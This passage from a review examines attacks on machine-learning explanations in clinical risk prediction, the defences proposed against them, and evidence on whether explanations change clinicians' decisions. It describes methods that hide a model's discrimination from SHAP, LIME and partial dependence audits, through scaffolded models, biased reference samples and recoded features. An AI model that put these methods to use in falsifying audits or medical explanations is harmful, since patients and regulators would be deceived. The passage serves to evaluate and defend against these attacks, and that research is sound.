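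## Which defences work, and do they suit clinical records?

Researchers developed most defences against explanation attacks for image networks. Of the 21 works on defence that Baniecki and Biecek list in their survey, nine ran tests on tabular data. Five of these guard against altered models rather than altered inputs. Two protect counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, and another explains a model's overall behaviour. Only the study by Wicker and colleagues protects the feature attributions of a single row, and it used credit and census data, not patients' records.

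A hospital therefore has little direct evidence and has to judge whether a defence's mechanism suits its data. For example, adding random noise to a diagnosis code produces a value that no record contains.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing leave the model alone and change only how the software calculates the map. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

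a(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇S(x + noiseⱼ)

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed softplus smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy in which softplus units replace the ReLUs. They found that a sharpness β of around 1 works well. Their limit on how much a saliency map can change is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives a tighter limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing agree for a network with a single ReLU, relu(w · x). The gradient is w wherever w · x is positive and zero elsewhere, so SmoothGrad returns w times the share of noisy copies of the input for which w · x is positive. If the noise along w follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β), that share equals the slope of a softplus unit with sharpness β/‖w‖. More noise corresponds to a smaller β. The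 proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but they found that the two kinds of map look alike there too.

The maximum function has one ReLU, so it shows the effect. At (0.51, 0.49), the plain gradient is (1, 0), while SmoothGrad gives (0.56, 0.44) with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature. LIME gave the same numbers when its points had the same spread, because a linear fit to the outputs at normally distributed points estimates the average slope.

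On manipulated photographs, lowering softplus's β restored the original map for all six explanation methods, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. But those attackers didn't know about the smoothing, so Dombrowski and colleagues also ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps. The resulting maps resembled the target less closely than those from attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though the images were changed as much or slightly more. The two defences did about equally well. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

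This is better evidence than most defences have, but for most methods, the attack on the softplus maps ran for fewer steps than the attack on the plain ones, often 500 instead of 1,500. A smoother network may need fewer steps, but a longer attack might also have been more successful.

The smoothed map also explains a different network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* tested the effect of replacing ReLUs with softplus units after training, using Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while a vision transformer's fell only from 67% to 59%. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original network for the prediction, so a user would not see such a drop, but the map could come from a copy that can no longer do the task. A larger β would reduce this distortion but give the map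 less protection.

Health records cause further problems for SmoothGrad. Its noise can turn a diabetes diagnosis recorded as 1 into 0.93, and it then uses the model's slope at that value, where the model has had no training. Softplus smoothing avoids this because it uses only the actual record. When missing lactate readings are filled in with the average, SmoothGrad still adds separate noise to every cell, but an error in one real reading would shift the average and change all the filled cells together. Adding noise to the real readings and then refilling the gaps would be more realistic.

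The explanation method can add instability when it estimates the values of absent features. *DynSHAP* (2026), which adapts SHAP to survival predictions that change over time, measured how much Gaussian noise in the input changed the explanations. On two of three datasets, a version that estimates absent features with fitted regressions was less stable than one that doesn't. On the third, whose data are sparse, both versions were less stable. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted there, so that any change to the input moved its predictions.

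Neither kind of smoothing works on a decision tree. A tree has no ReLUs to replace, and its slope is zero at nearly every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns zero. Averaging SHAP values over noisy copies would still work. In the two-test score, creatinine received all the credit at 1.51 and none at 1.49. With noise that matches creatinine's published measurement error and within-person variation (a standard deviation of about 0.11), its average credit is 0.53 at 1.51 and 0.47 at 1.49. That seems a fairer description of a value so close to the threshold, but these figures are only a calculation, and the averaging has not been tested as a defence.

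### Training the network to have stable explanations

Chen and colleagues (2019) changed the network instead, with a method called robust attribution regularization. Baniecki and Biecek describe it as forcing integrated gradients to stay the same under attack. In simplified form, training minimises

prediction error + λ · max D(a(x), a(x + δ))

where the maximum covers every change δ within the budget and λ sets how much stability counts. Each training step thus contains a small explanation attack, which the network learns to resist.

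Later methods penalise curvature directly, using an approximate Hessian. Joo and colleagues penalise the angle between neighbouring gradients instead of the distance between them, so a map that has only become uniformly brighter doesn't count as changed.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* compared several kinds of training on Imagenette. Sensitivity in the table is the largest change an attack could cause in the simple gradient (rescaled to length 1), minus a penalty for any change in the output. Without the penalty, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36° between the maps before and after the attack, and 0.10 to about 6°.

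| Training | Accuracy, ResNet50 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 | Accuracy, transformer | Sensitivity, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Trained on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The last row is the paper's own proposal. A high learning rate makes training leave sharply curved regions, and the paper argues that the resulting network has flatter gradients too. This adds no computing time, whereas the gradient penalty makes training about four times slower.

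Stability does not appear to reduce accuracy here, but the standard network was a weak comparison. For ResNet50, the last row differs from the first only in its learning rate, so the six-point gain in accuracy came from better tuning. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Noack and colleagues, training on attacked images lowered accuracy by about five points, and a gradient penalty lowered it by nearly ten.

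The sensitivity figures may also be too low, because the attack may have missed larger changes. It followed the curvature of the log-probability, which in a ReLU network comes only from the final softmax. That curvature doesn't capture the abrupt changes in gradient where the network's linear pieces meet, which is why earlier attacks replaced ReLU with softplus.

For a model like RETAIN, the paper's result on attention matters more. Training that stabilised gradients often failed to stabilise attention weights, and sometimes made them less stable. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so the more a model can concentrate its attention, the further an attacker can move it. Reversing a 60 to 40 split of attention between two hours moves the weights by 0.28 in the L2 norm, while reversing a 99 to 1 split moves them by 1.39. A higher learning rate tends to produce larger weights and more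 concentrated attention. When softmax was replaced with attention whose weights needn't add up to 1, the training did stabilise attention, but only with some activation functions, and a hospital making this change couldn't reuse a pretrained model. RETAIN also applies softmax across time, though these experiments used only images.

The nearest clinical evidence comes from text. Ivankay and colleagues found that training for stable attributions helped on drug reviews and cancer abstracts, but they reported no such result for discharge summaries. For structured records, the attack used in training would have to make only plausible changes, adding or removing whole codes and editing readings before software fills in missing values. Otherwise the network would learn to resist changes that nobody could make to a record.

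Decision trees have no gradients to penalise. For neural networks explained with SHAP, limiting the slope is enough. The weight decay that Lin and colleagues tested lowers the slope with much less computation than a curvature penalty.

### Guarantees that no small change can break

A defence that survives one attack may fail against another. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount.

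According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), Levine and colleagues (2019) produced the first certificate for saliency maps. They made many noisy copies of an image, kept only the strongest part of each copy's gradient map, and averaged the results. Because a small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, they could calculate a minimum top-k overlap between the averaged maps before and after any change within an L2 budget. Later work tightened this bound and extended it to other norms.

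A minimum overlap doesn't say which features are safe. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They mark the top K% of pixels in every noisy copy as important and the rest as unimportant. If more than a share τ of the copies agree about a pixel, they certify it, and otherwise they abstain. The guarantee holds for any change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10.

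For the sepsis patient, the software would make 100 noisy copies of her five values and list the top two features in each. If lactate appears in about 90 of the 100 lists, one can be 99.9% sure that its true share exceeds 75%. Lactate then stays in the top two for most noisy copies, even if an attacker changes the record by up to 0.10 standard deviations. The invented attack had an L2 size of 0.15, so covering it would take noise of about 0.23. The guarantee covers the vote's result, so the screen must show that result, not just the explanation of the original record.

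The certified radius is tiny for photographs. An attack that changes all 150,528 values of a colour image by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale has an L2 size of about 12 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, roughly 120 times the radius. The radius comes much closer to covering changes to a short table. If 19 blood tests each shift by 3.1% of their range, which is about one standard deviation of normal variation on the earlier assumptions, the L2 size is 0.135, only slightly above the radius.

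Filled-in values use up the budget quickly. In the earlier example, one edit of 0.3 to a lactate reading also changed 45 filled-in cells by 0.1 each, for a total change to the grid of 0.73 in the L2 norm. Certifying the readings instead of the grid would avoid this.

Diagnosis codes need a different kind of noise, such as flipping each code at random. If each code has a 10% chance of being flipped, changing one code in the real record can make any given noisy copy at most nine times as likely. Lactate is then safe against a single changed code only if it ranks near the top in more than 94.4% of the copies. But with 5,000 possible codes, each copy would contain about 500 false diagnoses. Lowering the probability to 0.1% reduces this to about five, but then lactate has to rank near the top in more than 99.95% of the copies. Confirming that takes nearly 14,000 copies, with lactate near the top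 in every one.

Tree ensembles are less of a problem. The method of Anani and colleagues needs only the finished explanation, so it could use TreeSHAP, and 100 runs of TreeSHAP per patient seem computationally feasible. A tree's structure also provides some guarantees directly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a tree's leaf as a region of stability, because no change within the leaf alters the prediction. The SHAP values can still jump within the leaf when a feature crosses a threshold on another branch. The paper also suggests showing doctors the SHAP values of similar patients next to the patient's own. This provides no guarantee, but a doctor could see that creatinine gets none of the credit for one patient and all of it for another who is nearly identical.

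Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that earlier certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee less stability than the explanation has. They propose a probabilistic guarantee that works with any model, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. They tested it on images and text. A guarantee that most changes are harmless suits accidental errors in a record better than a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the harmful changes.

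### When a stable explanation is wrong

Even a certified explanation can be wrong about what the model used. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises this objection to training for stability, since a very stable map may point to a misleading region. It proposes training the network on attacked inputs while aligning its explanations with regions that people have marked as relevant. But a map that matches people's judgement may still not show what the model used. If a network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map highlights the label, even if a radiologist thinks it shouldn't matter.

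Faithfulness needs its own test, because stability tests only compare a model's explanations before and after a slight change to the input. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) defines fidelity by removal, meaning that removing the features with high scores should reduce the model's performance most. This checks a single explanation against the model's output.

Anani and colleagues measured both, and also tested whether each map highlighted the right place. To test location, they joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of certified important pixels that fell in the correct quarter. A map unrelated to the content would score about 25%.

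At the last layer of ResNet-18, the simple gradient and guided backpropagation had very high certification rates but located the correct photograph no better than chance. They produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, so noise changed little. At the input layer, the simple gradient located the right photograph well, but hardly any of its pixels could be certified. LRP and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the model's output, gave the best balance between certification and location. LRP did poorly under random noise in Kamath and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because LRP has several variants and because Anani and colleagues usually counted a much larger top group.

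The removal test was also flawed, because deleting the grid-like patterns sharply reduced the network's confidence and so made the uninformative maps look faithful. Anani and colleagues think the regular holes disrupted the prediction even though the patterns didn't mark anything relevant to it.

On a clinical table, the result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed value. SHAP itself replaces a value such as lactate with an average or another patient's value, so a test that does the same is likely to favour SHAP. Removing a diabetes code while leaving insulin in the drug list creates a combination that is rare in the model's training data. A fairer test would replace related entries together, with values from similar patients.

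### Averaging several explanations

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the maps from several attribution methods. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example in which an attack changes the guided backpropagation map but leaves the average of three other methods' maps close to the original.

Averaging protects partly by diluting a change in any one method. In the invented sepsis attack, heart rate's share rose from 0.05 to 0.30 and lactate's fell from 0.40 to 0.10. Suppose the hospital averages four methods that gave the same shares before the attack, and the attack changes only one of them. Heart rate's average share then rises to 0.11, while lactate's falls to 0.33 but still ranks first.

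Averaging offers no protection if an attack changes all four maps. This is plausible because gradient-based methods are closely related, and attacks designed for one can also fool others. An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the average directly.

It is also unclear what the averaged explanation means. A simple gradient is a slope, a SHAP value is a contribution in percentage points, and an attention weight is neither. They can be rescaled and added, but the result no longer accounts for the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk. Gradient methods can't be applied to tree ensembles, which leaves mainly SHAP and LIME, and both respond to the trees' thresholds.

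Averaging across models makes more sense. If a hospital trains several models on resampled patients and averages their predictions, averaging their SHAP values gives the exact SHAP values of the combined model. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) shows why a single model may be a poor guide to which predictors matter. On data from Framingham, a long-running heart study, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but near the bottom in others. The paper describes this disagreement as a drawback of combining models, because it makes the combined model harder to interpret.

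Researchers disagree about how to handle arbitrary choices between correlated features in boosted trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites an argument for explaining one large ensemble instead of averaging explanations from separate models, because one ensemble gives a single consistent answer. But each tree in a boosted ensemble corrects the trees before it. If an early tree happens to choose systolic over diastolic pressure, there is less left for diastolic pressure to explain, and adding trees doesn't undo that choice. Comparing separate models at least shows that the choice was arbitrary. Averaging their explanations deals with accidents of training, but it hasn't been shown to stop someone who edits the record.

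### Using explanations to spot altered records

Nielsen and colleagues say an ideal explanation would ignore small harmless changes but react when an attack changes the prediction. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, used that reaction to detect attacks. They trained RETAIN to predict death in MIMIC-III and hypertension in Henan-Renmin, a dataset of 110,300 patients with 62 features each. The LAVA attack reduced its accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin. They tested whether SHAP values could distinguish altered records from genuine ones. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

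| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on SHAP values of genuine and altered records | 77% | 81% |
| Auto-encoder trained on genuine SHAP values | 65% | 53% |
| Variational auto-encoder trained on genuine SHAP values | 66% | 53% |
| Density of the model's internal activations | 67% | 67% |

The first detector beat the existing density method by at least ten points, but it was trained on examples of the attack. On chest X-rays, a detector of this type was almost perfect against the attack it was trained on but scored 46% to 58% against another. The auto-encoders are meant to catch unfamiliar attacks. The variational one scored 86% to 88% against them on X-rays, but both were close to chance on Henan-Renmin. Both also still needed a classifier trained on altered examples to judge how much reconstruction error was suspicious.

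A detector with this accuracy is hard to use because few real records are altered. If one record in 1,000 is altered and the detector correctly classifies 77% of both altered and genuine records, it would flag about 300 genuine records for every altered one it caught.

These were all prediction attacks. An explanation attack can choose its target so that the SHAP values look ordinary, but they must still add up to the patient's predicted risk. A detector that checks the explanation and the risk together might flag a patient who is predicted to die but whose explanation looks like a survivor's. Watson and Al Moubayed leave attacks that keep SHAP values unchanged to future work. Defences can also interfere with each other, because a more stable explanation changes less when a record is altered, which gives this detector a weaker signal.

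SHAP-based detection suits clinical codes and tree ensembles because it doesn't require adding noise to the inputs or computing a gradient. Where missing test results have been filled in, the detector may learn to recognise unusual patterns of missing tests instead of tampering, so it would need to be trained on genuine records from wards that test patients at different rates.

### Models that explain themselves

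The weights of a logistic regression already explain it, and small changes to a record can only reorder contributions that were nearly tied. An additive model keeps much of this protection but allows each feature its own curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In an additive model, lactate's contribution is the height of its curve at the patient's value. Interventional SHAP gives the same value minus the average height among the reference patients. Changing heart rate can't alter lactate's contribution. If lactate's curve never rises or falls by more than 0.4 log-odds per mmol/L, an edit of 0.3 mmol/L changes its contribution by at most 0.12 log-odds. The analyst can read this limit from the curve, without making noisy copies of the record or running a special attack.

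An additive model can still give unstable explanations if its curves have steps. The two-test score is additive, yet small changes to creatinine and urea nitrogen moved all the credit from one to the other. Additive models built from small trees have steps of this kind. But an analyst can see a step by plotting the curve, and can replace it with a slope before anyone uses the model. Nobody would find such a step by looking through a forest of hundreds of deep trees.

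Diagnosis codes suit an additive model. A diabetes code adds a fixed amount when it is present, so an attacker can change its contribution only by adding or deleting the whole diagnosis. The model can also give a missing lactate value its own term instead of filling in an average, so the screen can list "lactate not measured" as a contribution.

Some additive models include terms for pairs of features, such as lactate and age, to capture effects that depend on both. Changing one feature in a pair can alter the credit it shares with the other, so the protection weakens as the analyst adds pairs. Leaving pairs out may reduce accuracy if the effect of one measurement depends on another, as it often might in intensive care. A hospital can measure this loss by fitting both kinds of model to its own patients' data.

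## Who could falsify a clinical explanation, and would it change care?

A hospital choosing between these defences needs to know who might attack. Someone who can edit a patient's record can try the explanation attacks described so far. A company that supplies the model has easier options, because it controls the model, the reference patients and how the data are coded.

| Who | What they can change | What a false explanation could gain them |
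|---|---|---|
| Staff member or intruder with access to the record | Diagnoses, results, notes | A doctor dismisses a correct warning |
| Someone who controls a monitor or wearable device | One stream of measurements | The same, with fewer values to work with |
| Hospital that bills an insurer | Diagnosis and procedure codes | A claim looks clinically justified |
| Insurer | Its own pricing or claims model | A price or refusal seems to rest on acceptable grounds |
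| Vendor, or a hospital promoting its own model | Model, reference patients, coding of features | Approval, a sale or a clean audit |

These motives follow from incentives and laboratory experiments, not from known cases of fraud.

### Would someone who can edit a record bother with the explanation?

Money is the most obvious motive. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues discuss upcoding, in which a provider looks for combinations of billing codes that raise its payment. They say this is arguably already an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms, and they expect insurers to require that an algorithm confirm certain diagnoses before payment. *Jekyll* (2021), which concerns fraud with altered medical images, makes a similar prediction and adds that healthcare systems generally have poor security.

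An attacker may not need access to the hospital's own system if the model reads data from a patient's devices. Imam (2024), in *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems*, discusses systems that use wearable sensors to keep a digital copy of a patient up to date. He warns that attackers can use the explanations to learn how the model works. But someone who controls a heart monitor can change only the heart rate, not the lactate, and has to choose each change before knowing the patient's next reading.

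There is a good case that none of these people would bother to falsify the explanation. An intruder who wants to harm a patient can delete a penicillin allergy from the record without involving a model. If he wants to mislead the model, he can attack its prediction and silence an alarm, which would still sound if he attacked only the explanation. A biller has even less reason to falsify the explanation, because insurers normally pay for codes, not explanations.

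A biller has a motive to falsify an explanation if somebody checks it before acting on the prediction. Suppose a hospital adds a false heart failure code and the insurer's model confirms the diagnosis. A reviewer who sees that the prediction rests almost entirely on that code may ask for the heart scan. The biller would prefer an explanation that attributes the prediction to laboratory results and drugs, so he might alter the prediction first and then the explanation.

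A saboteur could have a reason to attack only the explanation. He could leave a correct sepsis warning in place but make its explanation look absurd, so that the doctor ignores the warning. The log would still show the correct warning, and the blame would probably fall on the doctor.

Both schemes work only if the reader takes the explanation seriously and the attacker knows a good deal about the model. Deleting an allergy from a record requires neither, so for someone who can only edit records, falsifying the explanation seems most useful for hiding another change.

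### Companies have a stronger motive

A vendor knows its own model, profits if the model looks sound, and often decides what an auditor may see. Some companies already have to show explanations to a regulator. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) describes guidelines for US state insurance regulators, under which insurers that set prices with tree-based models should plot each predictor's relationship to the outcome and give a rational explanation for it.

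Xin and colleagues also show how an insurer could falsify a partial dependence plot, a graph of the model's average prediction as one feature varies. The plot combines each value of that feature with every person's other features, which creates some unrealistic people. Xin and colleagues changed the model's output only for those unrealistic combinations. In tests on car insurance claims and criminal records, this hid the model's discrimination from the plots while leaving almost all the original predictions unchanged.

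A company that only hosts someone else's model could also falsify its explanations. The attack in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* requires neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. The host shuffles the model's scores among people, for example by giving men the highest scores and women the lowest. The average score stays the same, so exact Shapley values assign no influence to gender. Common SHAP software estimates these values, and its estimates can partly reveal the shuffling.

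### Hiding a bias from SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME also run the model on artificial records, and many of these look unrealistic. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploit this with a model that contains two others:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The biased model f makes decisions about real people, while the harmless model ψ processes most queries from the explanation software. To separate the two kinds of input, the vendor alters real records as LIME or SHAP would, then trains a detector to distinguish the altered records from the originals. In the experiments, the detector was a random forest with 100 trees.

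Slack and colleagues tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants. The harmless model used a single decoy feature, which was repayment size relative to income for the loan applicants and an invented feature unrelated to race for the other two groups.

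| Dataset | LIME ranks the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first | Decisions unchanged, model built to fool LIME | Decisions unchanged, model built to fool SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. For one defendant, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42.

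The attack on SHAP is weaker than it looks. The detector misclassified some real people's records as artificial and passed them to the harmless model, which changed the decisions for 9% to 25% of the real people in the test sets. The vendor therefore removed some of the discrimination it wanted to hide. With two decoys instead of one, the attack pushed race out of first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. SHAP values must add up to a fixed total, so the credit tends to spread over several features, including race.

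The detector also has to be good. LIME was easy to fool once the detector's F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP could be partly fooled from about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. Changing the settings helped an auditor little, since the attack worked equally well with different neighbourhood widths for LIME and with 5 or 15 groups of reference people for SHAP instead of 10. Using both methods helped more, because a model built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP.

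None of these datasets contains patients. Clinical measurements are often strongly related, so artificial records may be easy to detect, which would help the attacker. But a real risk model uses dozens of features, and hiding one influence among many is a different task from hiding the only one. The trick also works only if the auditor is limited to querying the model. If the vendor hands over the model, a competent auditor should notice that it contains a detector and a second model.

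### Choosing convenient reference patients

A company can also falsify SHAP values without changing the model. Suppose a risk score adds 10 points for each mmol/L of lactate and 10 for each mg/dL of creatinine. A patient with a lactate of 4.0 and a creatinine of 2.0 scores 60. The table shows her SHAP values computed against two sets of reference patients, each with an average score of 30.

| Reference patients' average lactate | Their average creatinine | SHAP value of lactate | SHAP value of creatinine |
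|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |

Lactate dominates the first explanation but ties with creatinine in the second. An auditor who compares the average scores of the two reference sets will find no difference.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, turned this weakness into an attack on fairness audits. In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model gives one group lower scores, and wants to know whether the model uses the sensitive feature directly. The company says its data are private and hands over only a sample. To choose that sample, it gives each candidate j a weight ωⱼ and, in simplified form, minimises

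|Σⱼ ωⱼφⱼ| + λW

where φⱼ is the sensitive feature's average SHAP value with candidate j as the only reference. W measures how far the weighted sample's scores differ from the scores of the whole group, and λ sets how much the company cares about avoiding detection.

Across 46 attacks, each with samples of 200 people, the sensitive feature's SHAP value fell by a median of about 90% on two datasets (criminal defendants and bank customers) and about 50% on two others (incomes and communities). In one income example, gender dropped from the largest negative attribution to sixth place. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the biased samples.

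Those tests compared only the model's scores. An auditor who could see the whole dataset could also check whether the sample had unusual ages or occupations. But hospitals have stronger reasons than most companies to withhold records, so privacy would sound like a convincing excuse for refusing access.

The attack also depends on the type of model. If the sensitive feature has only two values and the model is additive, as in the previous section, the feature's SHAP value is the same for every reference person in the other group. The company then can't change that value by choosing different people. For the attack to work on a two-valued feature such as gender, the feature's effect must depend on other features.

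Laberge and colleagues falsified explanations of the difference between groups, not explanations for individual patients. For individual patients, the accidental variation between reference samples described earlier is already a reason for caution.

### Recoding age or race

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, change how the data represent a feature before SHAP explains the prediction, without changing the model or the choice of reference people. If an analyst replaces every age from 50 to 75 with 62, our 68-year-old patient and a 55-year-old reference patient are both recorded as 62, so SHAP gives age no credit.

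One study tested whether grouping a feature's values could make it look less important, using XGBoost models on US census data from Virginia. For one person, grouping age into 12 equal ranges reduced its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth place. The study then used an automated search of 300 attempts to find the boundaries that made age look least important. This generally worked better than equal ranges.

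An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking whether each person's SHAP values still add up to the model's original decision. On the income data, they did for 88.6% of people when age was divided into two groups and 94.6% when it was divided into seven, so the check would find contradictions for 5% to 11% of people. Recoding race was harder to detect. In a model of public health insurance coverage, putting Black and White people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the sums still matched for 98% of people.

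In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the recoded data, and age moved by up to 20 places. This is weaker evidence of a false explanation, because a model trained on broad age groups may really depend less on age.

Clinical data offer many opportunities for this kind of recoding. An analyst can record age in years or decades, and kidney function as a creatinine value or a disease stage. Each choice has respectable precedents, so an auditor would struggle to prove intent.

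### When doctors correct the explanation

An explanation can also become misleading even when everyone involved means well. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. A method related to SHAP explains each dose, including the joint effects of pairs of features. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers added penalties to the explanation method wherever its results conflicted with medical knowledge, but they didn't change the network that recommends the doses.

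The explanations began to look much more sensible. Their top ten features included 80.6% of the experts' own top features, up from 58.6%. The experts judged 74.3% of items to have the right feature, direction and size, up from 52.5%.

In one case, a patient had received 3 units of insulin before lunch instead of 6, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense, and the corrected explanation showed it as a reason to raise the dose. But if the network really did treat it as a reason to lower the dose, the correction hid a dangerous error that the original explanation had revealed.

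He and colleagues compared the explanations with a test that measures each feature's overall importance to the network, and previous insulin doses mattered in both. That test can't show whether the corrected explanation gives the right direction for a single patient. Experts can judge whether an explanation is medically sound, but they can't tell from its plausibility whether it describes the network.

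### What an auditor can do

The most direct response is to test the predictions instead of the explanations. The two-part model still discriminates by race in its decisions about most real people, so auditors can find the bias by comparing decisions for similar people of different races. They can counter the other two attacks by drawing the reference sample themselves and starting from the original, uncoded data. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover data engineering decisions.

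The conditional version of SHAP draws on similar patients, so it avoids most of the artificial records that the two-part model exploits. But its stability guarantee is weak, and it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose combining LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's two values. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment on criminal defendants and got nearly the same results. With SHLIME, explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

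Multiplication is a strange choice for this purpose because fooling one method is enough to hide race. If an attack reduces race's LIME value to zero, the product is zero however large the SHAP value is. Multiplying also loses the sign, because a feature that lowers the score according to both methods gets a positive product. An auditor would learn more by comparing the two explanations and investigating any large disagreement. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used detectors built against LIME or SHAP, not SHLIME.

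### Do explanations change what clinicians do?

A false explanation can harm a patient only if a clinician acts on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only an AI model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

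The table compares their results for the normal model with two smaller studies. One is the insulin study. The other, in which neurosurgeons read brain scans with SmoothGrad maps, comes from the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

| Task and participants | Measure | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians | Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
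| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin dose, 8 clinicians | Average error, units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Adding explanations made no statistically significant difference in the second and third studies. In the first, the gain was 2.9 points without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and 4.4 with them (2.0 to 6.9), and these intervals largely overlap. Clinicians in the insulin study saw the same cases in the same order of conditions, at least a week apart, so part of the improvement may come from practice.

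Jabbour and colleagues also showed participants deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted heart failure for patients with a high body mass index. These models reduced participants' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, even though the heat maps highlighted regions unrelated to the diagnosis. If clinicians overlook a bias when the explanation reveals it, a vendor has little reason to falsify that explanation.

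The experiment closest to the sepsis example had a similar result. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors. The model's recommendations influenced the prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation didn't increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether the explanations had affected them.

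The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the relevant area marked were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a more general explanation of the model's reasoning. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the area seems to make advice more persuasive, which helps only if the advice is right.

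These studies measure the benefit of genuine explanations but not the harm from false ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but it tested only correct advice.

The insulin study came closest to testing an explanation attack. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled which features were paired with which contributions. Experts checked that none of the resulting items was medically plausible, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss. Junior doctors were the most affected.

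This is direct evidence that a false explanation can affect treatment decisions even when the recommendation stays the same, but it comes from only eight clinicians and ten cases. A real attack could have a larger or smaller effect, because an attacker would choose a plausible explanation. Such an explanation might mislead experienced doctors too, but it might also disturb them less than an obviously nonsensical one.

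### Should doctors rely on these explanations at all?

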